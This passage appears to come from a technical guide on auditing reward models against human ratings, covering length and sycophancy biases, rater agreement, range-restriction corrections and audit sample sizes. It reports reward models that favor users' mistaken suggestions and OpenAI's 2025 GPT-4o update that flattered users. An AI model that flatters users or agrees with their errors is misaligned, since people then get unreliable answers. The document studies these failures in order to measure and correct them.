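*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measures biases in five reward models directly, using answers whose correctness is known. To test for length bias, the researchers wrote three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one of about 170 words, a correct but padded one of about 480, and an incorrect one of about 180. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The oldest of the five models did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred the incorrect answer to the padded correct one because it was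 shorter.

All five reward models preferred wrong answers stated bluntly to wrong answers that began by admitting doubt. Adding the same admission to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model had answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the part of a model's internal activity associated with length reduced the length bias. However, the same method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

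These results don't show how far an audit would be off, because Fein and colleagues tested reward models, not raters. An audit will expose a reward model's bias unless the raters share it. For length, the danger also looks smaller than in the worked example. When the researchers scored 64 responses to each prompt, the correlation between score and length within prompts averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. If the reward model in the running example correlated 0.10 with length, its correlation with quality would be 0.70, fairly close to the standard 0.64. Several small biases could add up, though, and the figures for sycophancy are much larger.

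Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found evidence that people's ratings contain systematic mistakes. They studied four benchmarks in which people had marked whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. They had five language models judge each sentence separately, then tested whether the human verdict tracked the worst sentence or the average one more closely. On two benchmarks it tracked the average more closely with all five models, and on the other two it did so with three of the five.

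Language model judges make mistakes too, so an annotator checked by hand some of the summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. The annotator confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as unsupported. Such summaries made up between 2% and 40% of all the summaries that people had passed, depending on the benchmark.

Tolerance of this kind depends on the response. Raters forgive a single false sentence more easily in a ten-sentence answer than in a two-sentence one, where it is easy to spot. If they all forgive it, they will agree with each other and with a reward model that doesn't penalize it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an automatic evaluator can then top a ranking by averaging the way people do, even if it doesn't check for errors more strictly than the others.

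Working conditions might also shift raters' judgments in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in raters' state during annotation systematically distort preference labels, and that the distortion carries over into the reward model. For example, if tiredness makes all raters prefer answers that are easy to read, it would raise agreement just as a preference for longer answers would.

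### What OpenAI's tests showed before the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Offline evaluations and user trials had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that something was off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the evaluations required before release measured it either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

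OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes was the use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

The company has not published the correlations needed to estimate how much of users' approval was a liking for agreement. A larger trial probably would not have helped, because more users of the same kind would have given the same favorable verdict with a smaller margin of error. The useful warning came from people who judged by a different standard, but they were too few and their complaint was too vague to outweigh the favorable trial results.

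### Do inter-rater correlations estimate reliability at all?

Personnel psychologists have argued about raters' shared and individual biases for decades. They commonly use the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees as the reliability of those ratings. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues trace the usual figure, 0.52, to a 1996 review that drew on 40 studies.

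Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, rejected the use of correlations between raters to estimate reliability. They argued that differences between raters are largely systematic and should not be treated as random error, and that the correlation can be either too high or too low. For example, two supervisors may disagree because one sees an employee with clients and the other sees the same employee managing deliveries. If both are right, the low correlation between them understates how much information the ratings contain. If they share a liking for something irrelevant, the correlation overstates it.

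Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that this confuses validity with reliability. They argued that if systematic influences on ratings ruled out reliability estimates, no measurement model would be usable in psychology. They held that the inter-rater correlation is the only suitable figure for correcting a validity coefficient, because it accounts for lenient raters, overall impressions that affect every judgment, slips and passing moods. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that the strict separation of reliability from validity was out of date, and that a model of measurement should reflect how people actually arrive at their ratings.

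For an audit of a reward model, part of the dispute is about how to define the true score. If it is the average rating from the whole pool, then the correlation between raters does estimate reliability, as Schmidt and colleagues maintain, and 0.64 is a sound estimate of how well the scores track average opinion. The shared influences that worry Murphy and DeShon are then a problem of validity, and just as serious. An auditor who fully accepts Schmidt and colleagues' reply still can't tell whether the reward model's correlation with quality is 0.43 or 0.76.

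The disagreement about individual leanings matters more in practice. In the running example's variance split, raters correlate at 0.50, but 75% of the variance in a rating is the rater's own stable opinion, setting aside differences in overall severity. For a developer who wants to predict what particular people will think, personal taste is signal. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.45 by the square root of 0.75 then gives 0.52, noticeably lower than the 0.64 obtained by dividing by the square root of 0.50.

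Nobody knows how much of the variation between supervisors should count as signal. In two samples, Jackson and colleagues found that effects tied to the rater explained over 49% of the variance in ratings, compared with just over 27% for employees' general performance. Counting even a moderate part of the rater effects as signal raised the estimated reliability considerably, but the researchers had to take a plausible proportion from studies of assessment centers, where trained observers watch candidates perform exercises.

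Murphy and DeShon's point that supervisors see different parts of an employee's work applies less to reward models, because the raters in an audit read the same response. These raters can still disagree legitimately, for example when one focuses on the code in an answer and the other on the explanation.

### Responses with more than one acceptable rating

Two raters can also disagree without either being wrong, because some questions have more than one right answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when instructions force raters to choose one. A remark may be toxic in one context and harmless in another, so a careful rater asked whether it is toxic would accept both "yes" and "no". A later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this rating indeterminacy. It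 differs from having no opinion, since the rater may have thought hard and concluded that both answers are reasonable.

Forced choices hide how many raters would accept either response. Suppose that 30% of raters accept only response A as the better one, 20% accept only B, and 50% think either choice is reasonable. If four in five of that last group pick A, perhaps because it comes first, A gets 70% of the votes (30% plus 40%). The result would look the same if 70% of raters firmly preferred A. An auditor would mark a reward model wrong for choosing B, even though 70% of the raters (20% plus 50%) would have accepted that choice.

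Guerdan and colleagues express the general case as a product of two matrices and a vector:

$$O=F\,E\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ lists the share of raters who would accept each set of answers after careful thought, $E$ describes their errors, $F$ describes how they pick one answer from a set, and $O$ is the distribution of answers that the auditor sees. Different combinations of $F$, $E$ and $\theta$ can produce the same $O$, so the auditor cannot recover $\theta$ from forced choices alone. The formula assumes that $E$ and $F$ are the same for every rater on a given item.

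The researchers used five commercial language models to judge the toxicity of online comments. The judge that the usual methods ranked best performed up to 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for several acceptable answers. To avoid the problem, an auditor can ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or offer "maybe" or "tie" with clear instructions on when to use it.

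### Checks that bring in outside information

Agreement within one pool of raters can't reveal the leanings they share, so an auditor needs information from elsewhere. One source is a second group of raters who are unlikely to have the same leanings, which also guards against criterion contamination. Suppose that experts with plenty of time rate the responses in the running example, that they don't share the original raters' liking for length, and that a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.60. The reward model's scores would correlate with those ratings at about 0.34 if the model shares the liking for length and at about 0.59 if it ignores length. With the original raters, the correlation was 0.45 in both cases.

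Comparing the two groups can also show whether they value different things. In this example, an expert's ratings and an original rater's ratings would correlate at 0.46. Dividing 0.46 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.60 and 0.50) gives 0.84. A value clearly below 1 means they do, though it doesn't show which group is closer to the developer's intentions.

*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of language model judges' tendency to favor their own output, includes a check of its human annotators against a more expert team. The experts labelled a random sample of 210 items that the annotators had rated. The annotators matched the experts 91% of the time on average, although Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators averaged only 0.28. Most items deserved the same label, which lowers alpha and makes a high match with the experts easier to achieve. Both teams used the same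 guidelines, so the comparison could not have exposed a fault in the guidelines.

The second group need not be experts. Omar and colleagues applied their replacement test to a dataset that records its annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four language models passed with all 123 annotators pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. A pooled audit could not have shown these failures, though they were narrow and some could be due to chance, given so many tests.

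Planted cases with known answers can reveal mistakes that every available rater makes. In the example with easy and hard pairs, an auditor could add 100 hard pairs for which someone has verified the better answer. A rater's accuracy on them would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, small enough to distinguish 60% from 40%. Pairs that differ in only one respect, such as padding or agreement with a mistaken user, can measure a particular bias in both the raters and the reward model. The simplest test is to swap the order of two responses. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two widely deployed language model judges that gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated a task (reliability above 0.95) but had a severe bias toward one position.

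Planted cases catch only the biases that someone thought to test for, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. They may also differ from the starting policy's responses, and they don't settle what counts as a bias. In the running example, an auditor could count words and find that length correlates at 0.39 with ratings and at 0.5 with scores, but some long answers are better because they explain more. The correlation between scores and quality is 0.43 if the raters' preference for length is entirely unjustified, 0.57 if half the weight they give to length is justified, and 0.64 if all of it is.

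When such doubts remain, a developer can report a range of validities instead of a single value. For the running example, the table shows the reward model's correlation with intended quality under different assumptions about a shared liking unrelated to quality.

| Part of the 0.50 that is shared liking | Scores ignore the liking | Scores correlate 0.25 with it | Scores correlate 0.50 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
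| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Suppose outside checks suggest that the shared liking accounts for no more than 0.15, and that the reward model's correlation with it lies between 0 and 0.5. The developer can then report a validity of 0.64 for average opinion and a range of 0.43 to 0.76 for intended quality. Rating more responses would not narrow that range, because the range comes from not knowing what the raters have in common.

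## Range restriction: how the choice of audited responses changes the correlation

The 200 responses in the running example are a random sample from the starting policy. In practice, developers may prefer to rate high-scoring responses, because ratings are scarce and those are the responses they would use. They may also rate only responses that passed a safety filter, or discard responses on which raters disagreed. These choices can change the correlation between scores and ratings even if the reward model and the raters stay the same. Psychologists call this range restriction, because it usually happens when the sample varies less than the population of interest.

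### Why a correlation depends on spread

*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives an example with 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. Their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.66, but among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the correlation is 0.43. People above the cutoff differ less in their SAT scores, so a larger share of the variation in their ACT scores comes from other things.

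The same happens with reward-model scores and ratings. Suppose that the average rating rises in a straight line with the score, with slope $b$, and that ratings scatter around the line with the same standard deviation $\sigma_e$ at every score. If the scores in a sample have standard deviation $s$, their correlation $r$ with the ratings satisfies

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}=\frac{b\,s}{\sigma_e}$$

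Choosing responses by their scores changes $s$ but leaves $b$ and $\sigma_e$ alone, so the left-hand side is proportional to the spread of the scores. Let $U$ be the standard deviation of scores among all responses divided by the standard deviation among the audited ones. The correlation among all responses is then

$$R=\frac{U\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2\,(U^2-1)}}$$

Karl Pearson published this correction in 1903, and psychologists usually call it Thorndike's Case 2, after a 1949 book on personnel selection. In the SAT example, the standard deviation of scores above the cutoff was 0.51 times that of the full sample. The formula corrects the correlation from 0.43 to 0.68, close to the actual 0.66.

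In the running example, scores correlate at 0.52 with the average of the two raters. If scores and ratings are jointly normal, other ways of choosing responses by score would give the following results.

| Responses audited | Standard deviation of scores (all responses = 1) | Correlation with the average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Top half by score | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Top tenth by score | 0.41 | 0.24 |
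| Middle half by score | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Top and bottom quarters by score | 1.36 | 0.64 |

All five rows describe the same reward model, so the correlation of 0.24 in the top tenth doesn't show that the model fails there. A straight-line relationship with constant scatter would give the same figure. The 0.64 in the last row equals the corrected validity only by coincidence. Leaving the middling responses out of the audit inflated it, and dividing it by the noise ceiling would raise it further. The deliberately unhelpful responses in Landesberg's study inflated a judge's pooled correlation in a similar way.

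Selecting responses by score doesn't change the slope of rating on score. In all five audits, the average rating should rise by about 0.90 points for each full-population standard deviation of score. A developer who only wants to predict the gain from keeping the better-scoring of two responses can therefore use the slope without correcting the correlation.

### Selection on the score

Case 2 assumes that ratings have a straight-line relationship with scores, that the scatter around the line is constant, and that selection depends only on the score. The formula therefore covers audits of best-of-n winners as well as audits of responses above a cutoff, because a response's chance of being kept in best-of-n depends only on its score. In the running example, winners of best-of-4 would have scores with a standard deviation of 0.70 and a correlation with the average rating of about 0.39, which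 Case 2 corrects back to 0.52.

The correction extrapolates from the responses the auditor observed to those the auditor did not. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) compares the data to an ellipse of points with one part cut away. The full shape can be recovered only if the missing part follows the same pattern as the rest. An audit of the top tenth includes none of the other 90% of responses, so a correlation of 0.52 for all responses depends largely on the assumption that the unaudited ones follow the same pattern.

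The correction is also imprecise. Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, simulated 5,000 groups of 500 applicants and corrected the correlation among those selected. The corrected values had a typical error of 0.06 when half the applicants were selected, 0.10 at 30% and 0.24 at 10%. They advise against correcting when fewer than 30% are selected, but warn that leaving a correlation uncorrected is more likely to mislead.

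That threshold is only a rough guide for an audit, because in the simulation a stricter cutoff also left fewer people, down to 50 at 10%. A developer can rate 200 responses from any part of the range. If all 200 came from the top tenth, the corrected correlation would have about twice the margin of error of a correlation from a random sample of 200.

### Selection by a filter or another model

Selection is indirect when it depends on something related to the score. Suppose a separate quality classifier removes the worse half of the responses before the audit, and its output correlates at 0.50 with both the reward model's scores and the average ratings. The observed validity then falls from 0.52 to 0.43. The spread of the scores falls by only 8%, so the Case 2 correction raises the estimate from 0.43 to only 0.46.

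The right formula is Thorndike's Case 3. Write $Z$ for the classifier's output, $X$ for the average rating and $U_Z$ for the ratio of standard deviations of $Z$, before and after filtering. Then

$$R_{SX}=\frac{r_{SX}+r_{ZS}\,r_{ZX}\,(U_Z^2-1)}{\sqrt{1+r_{ZS}^2\,(U_Z^2-1)}\;\sqrt{1+r_{ZX}^2\,(U_Z^2-1)}}$$

where each $r$ is a correlation in the filtered sample. This gives 0.52, but it requires the developer to have kept the classifier's outputs, including those for rejected responses. If several recorded variables drove the selection, a matrix version by Lawley handles them together. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* applies it to medical students whom universities had chosen by both school grades and test scores.

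Using the wrong formula can cause a sizable error in the estimated correlation. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a university that admits the top 10% of applicants by the sum of a test score and school grades. The test's true correlation with later success was 0.60. The formula for direct selection gave estimates that were 0.14 too low on average, even after an adjustment for the role of grades, while those from the formula for indirect selection were only 0.02 too low.

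A newer method, Case IV, needs only the spread of the scores. *Revisiting Case IV* objects that the method relies on an untestable assumption, that the unobserved selection variable has no partial correlation with performance. Even if that assumption held, Case IV would give the same 0.46 as Case 2 here, because it differs by allowing for random error in the predictor, and a fixed reward model has none.

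Another option is to treat the unaudited responses as having missing ratings and estimate the correlation with standard methods for missing data. This works if the chance that a rating is missing depends only on recorded variables. For indirect selection at 30%, Pfaffel and colleagues found a typical error of 0.06 with these methods and 0.08 with Case 3. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* extends the idea to two-valued outcomes, which are closer to preference labels.

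Selection can also reverse a comparison between reward models. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, give an example in which two predictors correlate with performance at 0.50 and 0.45, and with each other at 0.50. If only the top 30% on the better predictor remain in the sample, its correlation with performance falls to 0.29 and the other's to 0.33. A developer who compares old and new reward models on responses the old one selected puts the old one at the same disadvantage.

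The correlation is harder to correct when the audited responses come from a tuned policy. Reinforcement learning changes a policy in ways that do not depend on the score alone and that no recorded variable captures. It can also make some kinds of response common that the starting policy almost never gives. None of Thorndike's formulas fits this case, so a developer who wants the validity on the starting policy's responses should sample from that policy.

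Before making any corrections, the developer has to decide which responses the estimate should describe. If the quality classifier will also run in deployment, before the reward model chooses among the remaining responses, the filtered responses are the population of interest. The validity on them is 0.43 and needs no range correction.

### Selection on the ratings

Suppose the developer keeps only responses with an above-average mean rating. The correlation falls to 0.34, as it did for the top half by score, but the slope also falls, from 0.90 rating points per standard deviation of score to about 0.4. The developer would therefore underestimate the gain from selection by more than half.

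*Direct Selection* explains that Case 2 still works with the roles of scores and ratings swapped. The correction then needs the standard deviation of ratings among all responses, which costs money to measure. Alexander, Hanges and Alliger, in *Correcting for Restriction of Range in Both X and Y*, offer a way to estimate the missing variances from the restricted sample. It is simpler to restore the discarded ratings if the developer collected them before discarding them.

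This kind of selection also makes the reliability estimate much too low. A response that one rater scored low stays in the sample only if the other rater scored it high, which weakens the correlation between their ratings. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated the same effect with two hiring tests that correlated at 0.50. Among people in the top half on the sum of the two tests, the correlation was 0.05. The Case 2 correction raised it only to 0.07.

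In the audit, the two raters' ratings would correlate at about 0.04, so their average would have a reliability of 0.08. Dividing 0.34 by the square root of 0.08 gives a validity of 1.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Dropping responses on which the raters disagree selects on the gap between the two ratings instead of their level. If the ratings are normal and both raters are equally noisy, that gap is unrelated to the average rating and to the score. Discarding the 32% of responses with the largest gaps would therefore leave the correlation between the score and the average rating at 0.52, with no range restriction to correct. But it would distort the correction for unreliability. The correlation between the raters would rise to 0.82, as kappa rose with filtering in the HelpSteer datasets, and the implied reliability of their average would rise to 0.90. The corrected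 validity would then be 0.55 instead of 0.64.

When a rating scale has a top and a bottom, raters have less room to disagree about very good and very bad responses. Discarding responses that raters disagree about may therefore leave too many very good and very bad ones in the sample and raise the correlation. No standard formula corrects for this.

With preference pairs, dropping those on which the raters disagree raises the measured accuracy. Suppose the two raters in the running example each choose the better response in random pairs. They agree on two thirds of the pairs. The reward model matches a single rater on 65% of all pairs, and it matches both raters on 72% of the pairs where they agree.

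If an audit drops the pairs on which two raters disagree, the auditor can correct for that selection exactly, without assuming normality or a linear relationship. The reward model matches exactly one of the two raters on each dropped pair, so its average accuracy on those pairs is 50%. If it scores 72% on the two thirds of pairs that were kept, its accuracy on all pairs is two thirds of 72% plus one third of 50%, or about 65%. The auditor needs to know only what share of pairs was dropped, provided that two people rated every pair and nobody could declare a tie.

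### Combining the corrections for range and noise

Range restriction affects reliability too. Random error in the ratings is as large in the top half as anywhere else, but the true scores vary less, so error makes up a larger share of the variance. If $\rho$ is the reliability among all responses, and the ratings in the audit have $v$ times the variance they have among all responses, the reliability in the audit is

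$$\rho_{\text{audit}}=1-\frac{1-\rho}{v}$$

In the top half by score, the variance of the average rating is 0.83 times its usual value, so reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.60. Three ways of combining the corrections for range and noise then give three different answers:

| Calculation, starting from the observed 0.34 | Corrected validity |
|---|---|
| Correct for noise with 0.60, then for range | 0.64 |
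| Correct for range, then for noise with 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Correct for range, then for noise with 0.60 | 0.67 |

The last row counts the restriction twice. After the range correction restores the full spread of scores, the noise correction should use the ratings' reliability across that full spread, which is 0.67. The opposite mistake, correcting for noise with 0.67 and then for range, gives 0.61. These errors are modest, but they grow as the selection narrows. For an audit of the top tenth, the mistake in the last row would give 0.69.

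*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) advises correcting for noise before range restriction in the usual hiring study, because the reliability estimate normally comes from the people already hired. The same order suits an audit in which two people rate only high-scoring responses. If the reliability estimate comes from a random sample, the range correction goes first. It also goes first when the developer has selected on the ratings themselves, because the errors in the selected ratings are then no longer independent of the true scores.

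Range restriction can considerably lower the observed reliability of job performance ratings. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, discuss a study in which managers rated nearly 10,000 supervisors on duties and abilities. The observed reliabilities averaged 0.51 and 0.55, and correcting for range restriction raised them to 0.64 and 0.69. Salgado and Moscoso warn that using uncorrected reliabilities can substantially overestimate validity.

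### The dispute over hiring tests

Personnel psychologists have recently argued over whether the range corrections used for decades were too large. In predictive validity studies, applicants take the test before hiring, so researchers can compare the spread of all applicants' scores with the spread among those hired. The difference is often large. In concurrent studies, researchers test current staff, whom the employer hired by some other method, so they have no applicant scores to compare. About 80% of the studies in the relevant meta-analyses are concurrent.

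For years, meta-analysts took an average correction from the studies that had applicant data and applied it to all of them. Sackett and colleagues argue that this overcorrects, because the spread among current staff is usually close to the applicants'. A hypothetical correlation of 0.25 would be corrected to 0.36 if staff scores varied two thirds as much as applicants' scores, but only to 0.26 if they varied 95% as much.

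The revised estimates, first published in 2022, are mostly lower than the standard ones from 1998, partly because of newer data. Both sets are also corrected for noise in job ratings.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical questionnaires, scored by what predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 |
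| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Structured interviews replaced work samples at the top of the ranking, and cognitive ability tests fell to fifth. Sackett and colleagues object to applying the correction formulas without a sound estimate of the applicants' spread, not to the formulas themselves. Without such an estimate, they recommend leaving the validity uncorrected and telling the client that it is probably an underestimate.

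Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged this reasoning and identified conditions under which studies of current staff do suffer serious restriction. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they endorse correction whenever the necessary information is available, and that they consider serious restriction uncommon in such studies. They say it requires a correlation above 0.70 between the test under study and whatever the employer originally used to hire, and an employer that hired no more than one applicant in ten.

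That threshold looks too relaxed for an audit of a reward model. The quality classifier above correlated at only 0.50 with the scores and removed half the responses, yet validity fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The drop was that large because the classifier also predicted the ratings fairly well, as a useful filter should.

Much of the dispute arises because hiring studies seldom record the spread of scores among all applicants. A developer can easily measure the equivalent spread for a reward model, because the model can score any number of responses that nobody has rated. With 10,000 unrated responses from the starting policy, the standard deviation of the scores would have a margin of error of about 1.4%. If the audit estimates the within-prompt correlation, the developer should also measure the spread within prompts, because differences between prompts would inflate the overall spread.

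A developer who selected responses by their score can correct the correlation knowing only the spread of the scores. Any other kind of selection also requires a record of how each response got into the audit.

### Responses unlike any in the audit

Case 2 uses only the ratio of spreads and ignores where the scores lie, so it is a poor way to predict the reward model's validity after optimization. Suppose reinforcement learning produces responses whose scores average four standard deviations above the starting policy's and have twice the spread. The formula raises the correlation from 0.52 to 0.77, as if optimization had made the reward model more accurate. It would give the same 0.77 if the scores averaged four standard deviations lower.

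The calculation assumes that the line and scatter seen in the audit also hold for scores outside the audited range. The audit provides no evidence for this, and the assumption fails if the relationship bends at high scores. When a developer corrects an audit of the top and bottom quarters, the unrated responses at least have scores between those of rated ones.

Responses with similar scores can also differ in kind. If the starting policy's high-scoring responses are mostly clear explanations and the tuned policy's are mostly flattery, the same score can go with a very different rating. Case 2 works for selection on the score because selection leaves the mix of responses at each score unchanged, but training can change that mix.

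Even best-of-n, which only selects among the starting policy's own responses, soon picks responses that score higher than any in the audit as n grows. The highest-scoring of 100 new responses has a one-in-three chance of outscoring all 200 audited ones, because each of the 300 is equally likely to score highest. With n = 1,000, the chance is five in six.

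## How large an audit must be, and how to spend the ratings

The corrected validity of 0.64 in the running example comes from only 200 responses, and another 200 from the same starting policy would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across such samples, and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

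### The margin of error of a corrected validity

For a correlation $r$ computed from $n$ responses, R Documentation's *var_error_r*, the manual page of a statistical function, gives the usual approximation:

$$\mathrm{SE}(r)=\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The observed validity of 0.45 therefore has a standard error of 0.057. *A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation* recommends $n-3$ in place of $n-1$, but finds all the common formulas largely unbiased for samples of at least 40.

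Correcting for rater noise divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability $\rho$, which enlarges the standard error in the same proportion. The reliability is itself an estimate and adds error of its own. If the two errors are independent, the corrected validity $c=r/\sqrt{\rho}$ has a relative error of

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(c)}{c}\approx\sqrt{\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(r)}{r}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\rho)}{2\rho}\right)^2}$$

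In the running example, the scores correlate at 0.52 with the average of the two raters, with a standard error of 0.052, or 10%. The two raters correlate with each other at 0.50, with a standard error of 0.053. Their average therefore has a reliability of 0.67, with a standard error of 0.047, or 7%. Correcting for rater noise divides the 0.52 by the square root of this reliability, which halves the 7% error to 3.5%. Adding the 10% and 3.5% errors in quadrature gives the corrected correlation of 0.64 a standard error of 10.6%, or 0.067.

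| Responses, each rated by two people | Standard error of the corrected validity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.136 | 0.37 to 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.067 | 0.50 to 0.77 |
| 800 | 0.034 | 0.57 to 0.70 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many responses, so a margin of ±0.10 needs about 350 and a margin of ±0.05 needs about 1,400. With 50 responses, the developer can't tell a mediocre reward model from an excellent one.

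The formula slightly overstates the standard error here because the errors in the validity and rater agreement estimates are not independent. If the sampled responses happen to vary more than usual in quality, both estimates go up, and dividing the validity by the square root of the agreement cancels part of the error. If everything is jointly normal, accounting for this dependence gives a standard error of 0.061 and an interval of 0.52 to 0.76.

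Estimating reliability adds little error in this example, but it can be the main source of error when raters barely agree. If the corrected validity were still 0.64 but the raters correlated at only 0.10, the interval from 200 responses would run from 0.14 to above 1.

Moss tested the interval psychologists use most often for corrected correlations, which treats reliability as exactly known. In simulations that corrected both measures for noise, it contained the true value 82% of the time on average instead of the intended 95%. It did well with samples of 400 and very badly below 200. Moss's alternative allows for error in all the estimates and contained the true value about 99% of the time, more often than intended. Moss applied both intervals to a study of 488 schoolchildren in which two measures of self-concept had a corrected correlation of 1.03. The standard interval started at 0.92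 and Moss's at 0.84, low enough that the two measures may well differ.

Preference pairs give less information than ratings. With 200 random pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points, and the range from 58.4% to 71.6% corresponds to correlations from 0.26 to 0.63. The same number of rated responses would narrow the correlation range to between 0.34 and 0.56. If scores and ratings are jointly normal, an auditor needs nearly three times as many pairs as rated responses for equal precision, and each pair has two responses to read.

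Comparing two reward models takes fewer responses if both score the same ones. Suppose their observed validities are 0.45 and 0.50 and their scores correlate at 0.80. On a shared sample of 200, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.039. With separate samples of 200, the standard error would be 0.077. A margin of error of 0.05 requires about 460 shared responses, compared with about 1,840 in each of two separate samples.

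### Bootstrap intervals and responses that share a prompt

These formulas assume normal data and independent responses. The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The auditor draws 200 responses at random, with replacement, from the 200 in the audit, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then recomputes everything from this new sample, including the reliability and the corrected validity. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serve as the interval.

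Recomputing the reliability in each bootstrap resample matters because otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the reliability. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), a study with synthetic data, describes a bootstrap of this kind for a regression coefficient corrected with a reliability of 0.861. It reports an interval of 0.788 to 0.955 before the correction and 0.915 to 1.109 after it, and states that the second includes the uncertainty in the reliability. But the second interval is the first divided by 0.861, which is the result you would get if the reliability were known exactly.

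The auditor also has to resample the right unit. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises choosing the unit to match the design of the evaluation. If an audit has 50 prompts with four responses each, the bootstrap should draw whole prompts, with all their responses and ratings. Drawing single responses would make the interval too narrow, because responses to the same prompt tend to repeat the same information.

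Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If each group contains $m$ observations, and two observations from the same group correlate at $g$, then

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\,g$$

and dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, applied the formula to language models that judged the same item ten times. The verdicts were so alike that ten of them carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When sampling the items themselves, Zhang and Martinez took at most one response per question, to keep them independent.

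An audit for best-of-n can't go that far, because a within-prompt correlation needs at least two responses to each prompt. The best compromise depends on how much the reward model's validity differs between prompts. Suppose that it averages 0.45 and varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2. Spreading 200 responses in different ways then gives roughly these standard errors for the average validity:

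| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error of the observed validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.086 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.074 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.082 |

With a single prompt, $g$ is only about 0.06, but the design effect is nearly 13, so the 200 responses are equivalent to about 16 independent ones. The interval of 0.50 to 0.77 in the running example therefore applies to that one prompt and is weak evidence about others. Using 100 prompts with two responses each is slightly worse than using 50 with four, because subtracting each prompt's average removes half the information when a prompt has only two responses.

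Ratings are also grouped by rater. If the same two people rate all 200 responses and one has unusual tastes, those tastes affect the ratings of every response, and resampling responses will not reveal this effect. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that tracked individual raters across items with simulations that did not. Tracking raters raised the total number of ratings needed for a significant result. On one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. An auditor with money for 400 ratings would do better to ask 20 people for 20 ratings each than two people for 200 each, even though differences in severity between raters then add some noise.

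### More responses or more raters

Suppose the developer has a budget for 400 ratings and already knows how reliable a single rating is, perhaps from earlier audits with the same instructions and rater pool.

| Design | Correlation with the ratings | Standard error of the corrected validity |
|---|---|---|
| 400 responses, one rating each | 0.45 | 0.056 |
| 200 responses, two ratings each | 0.52 | 0.063 |
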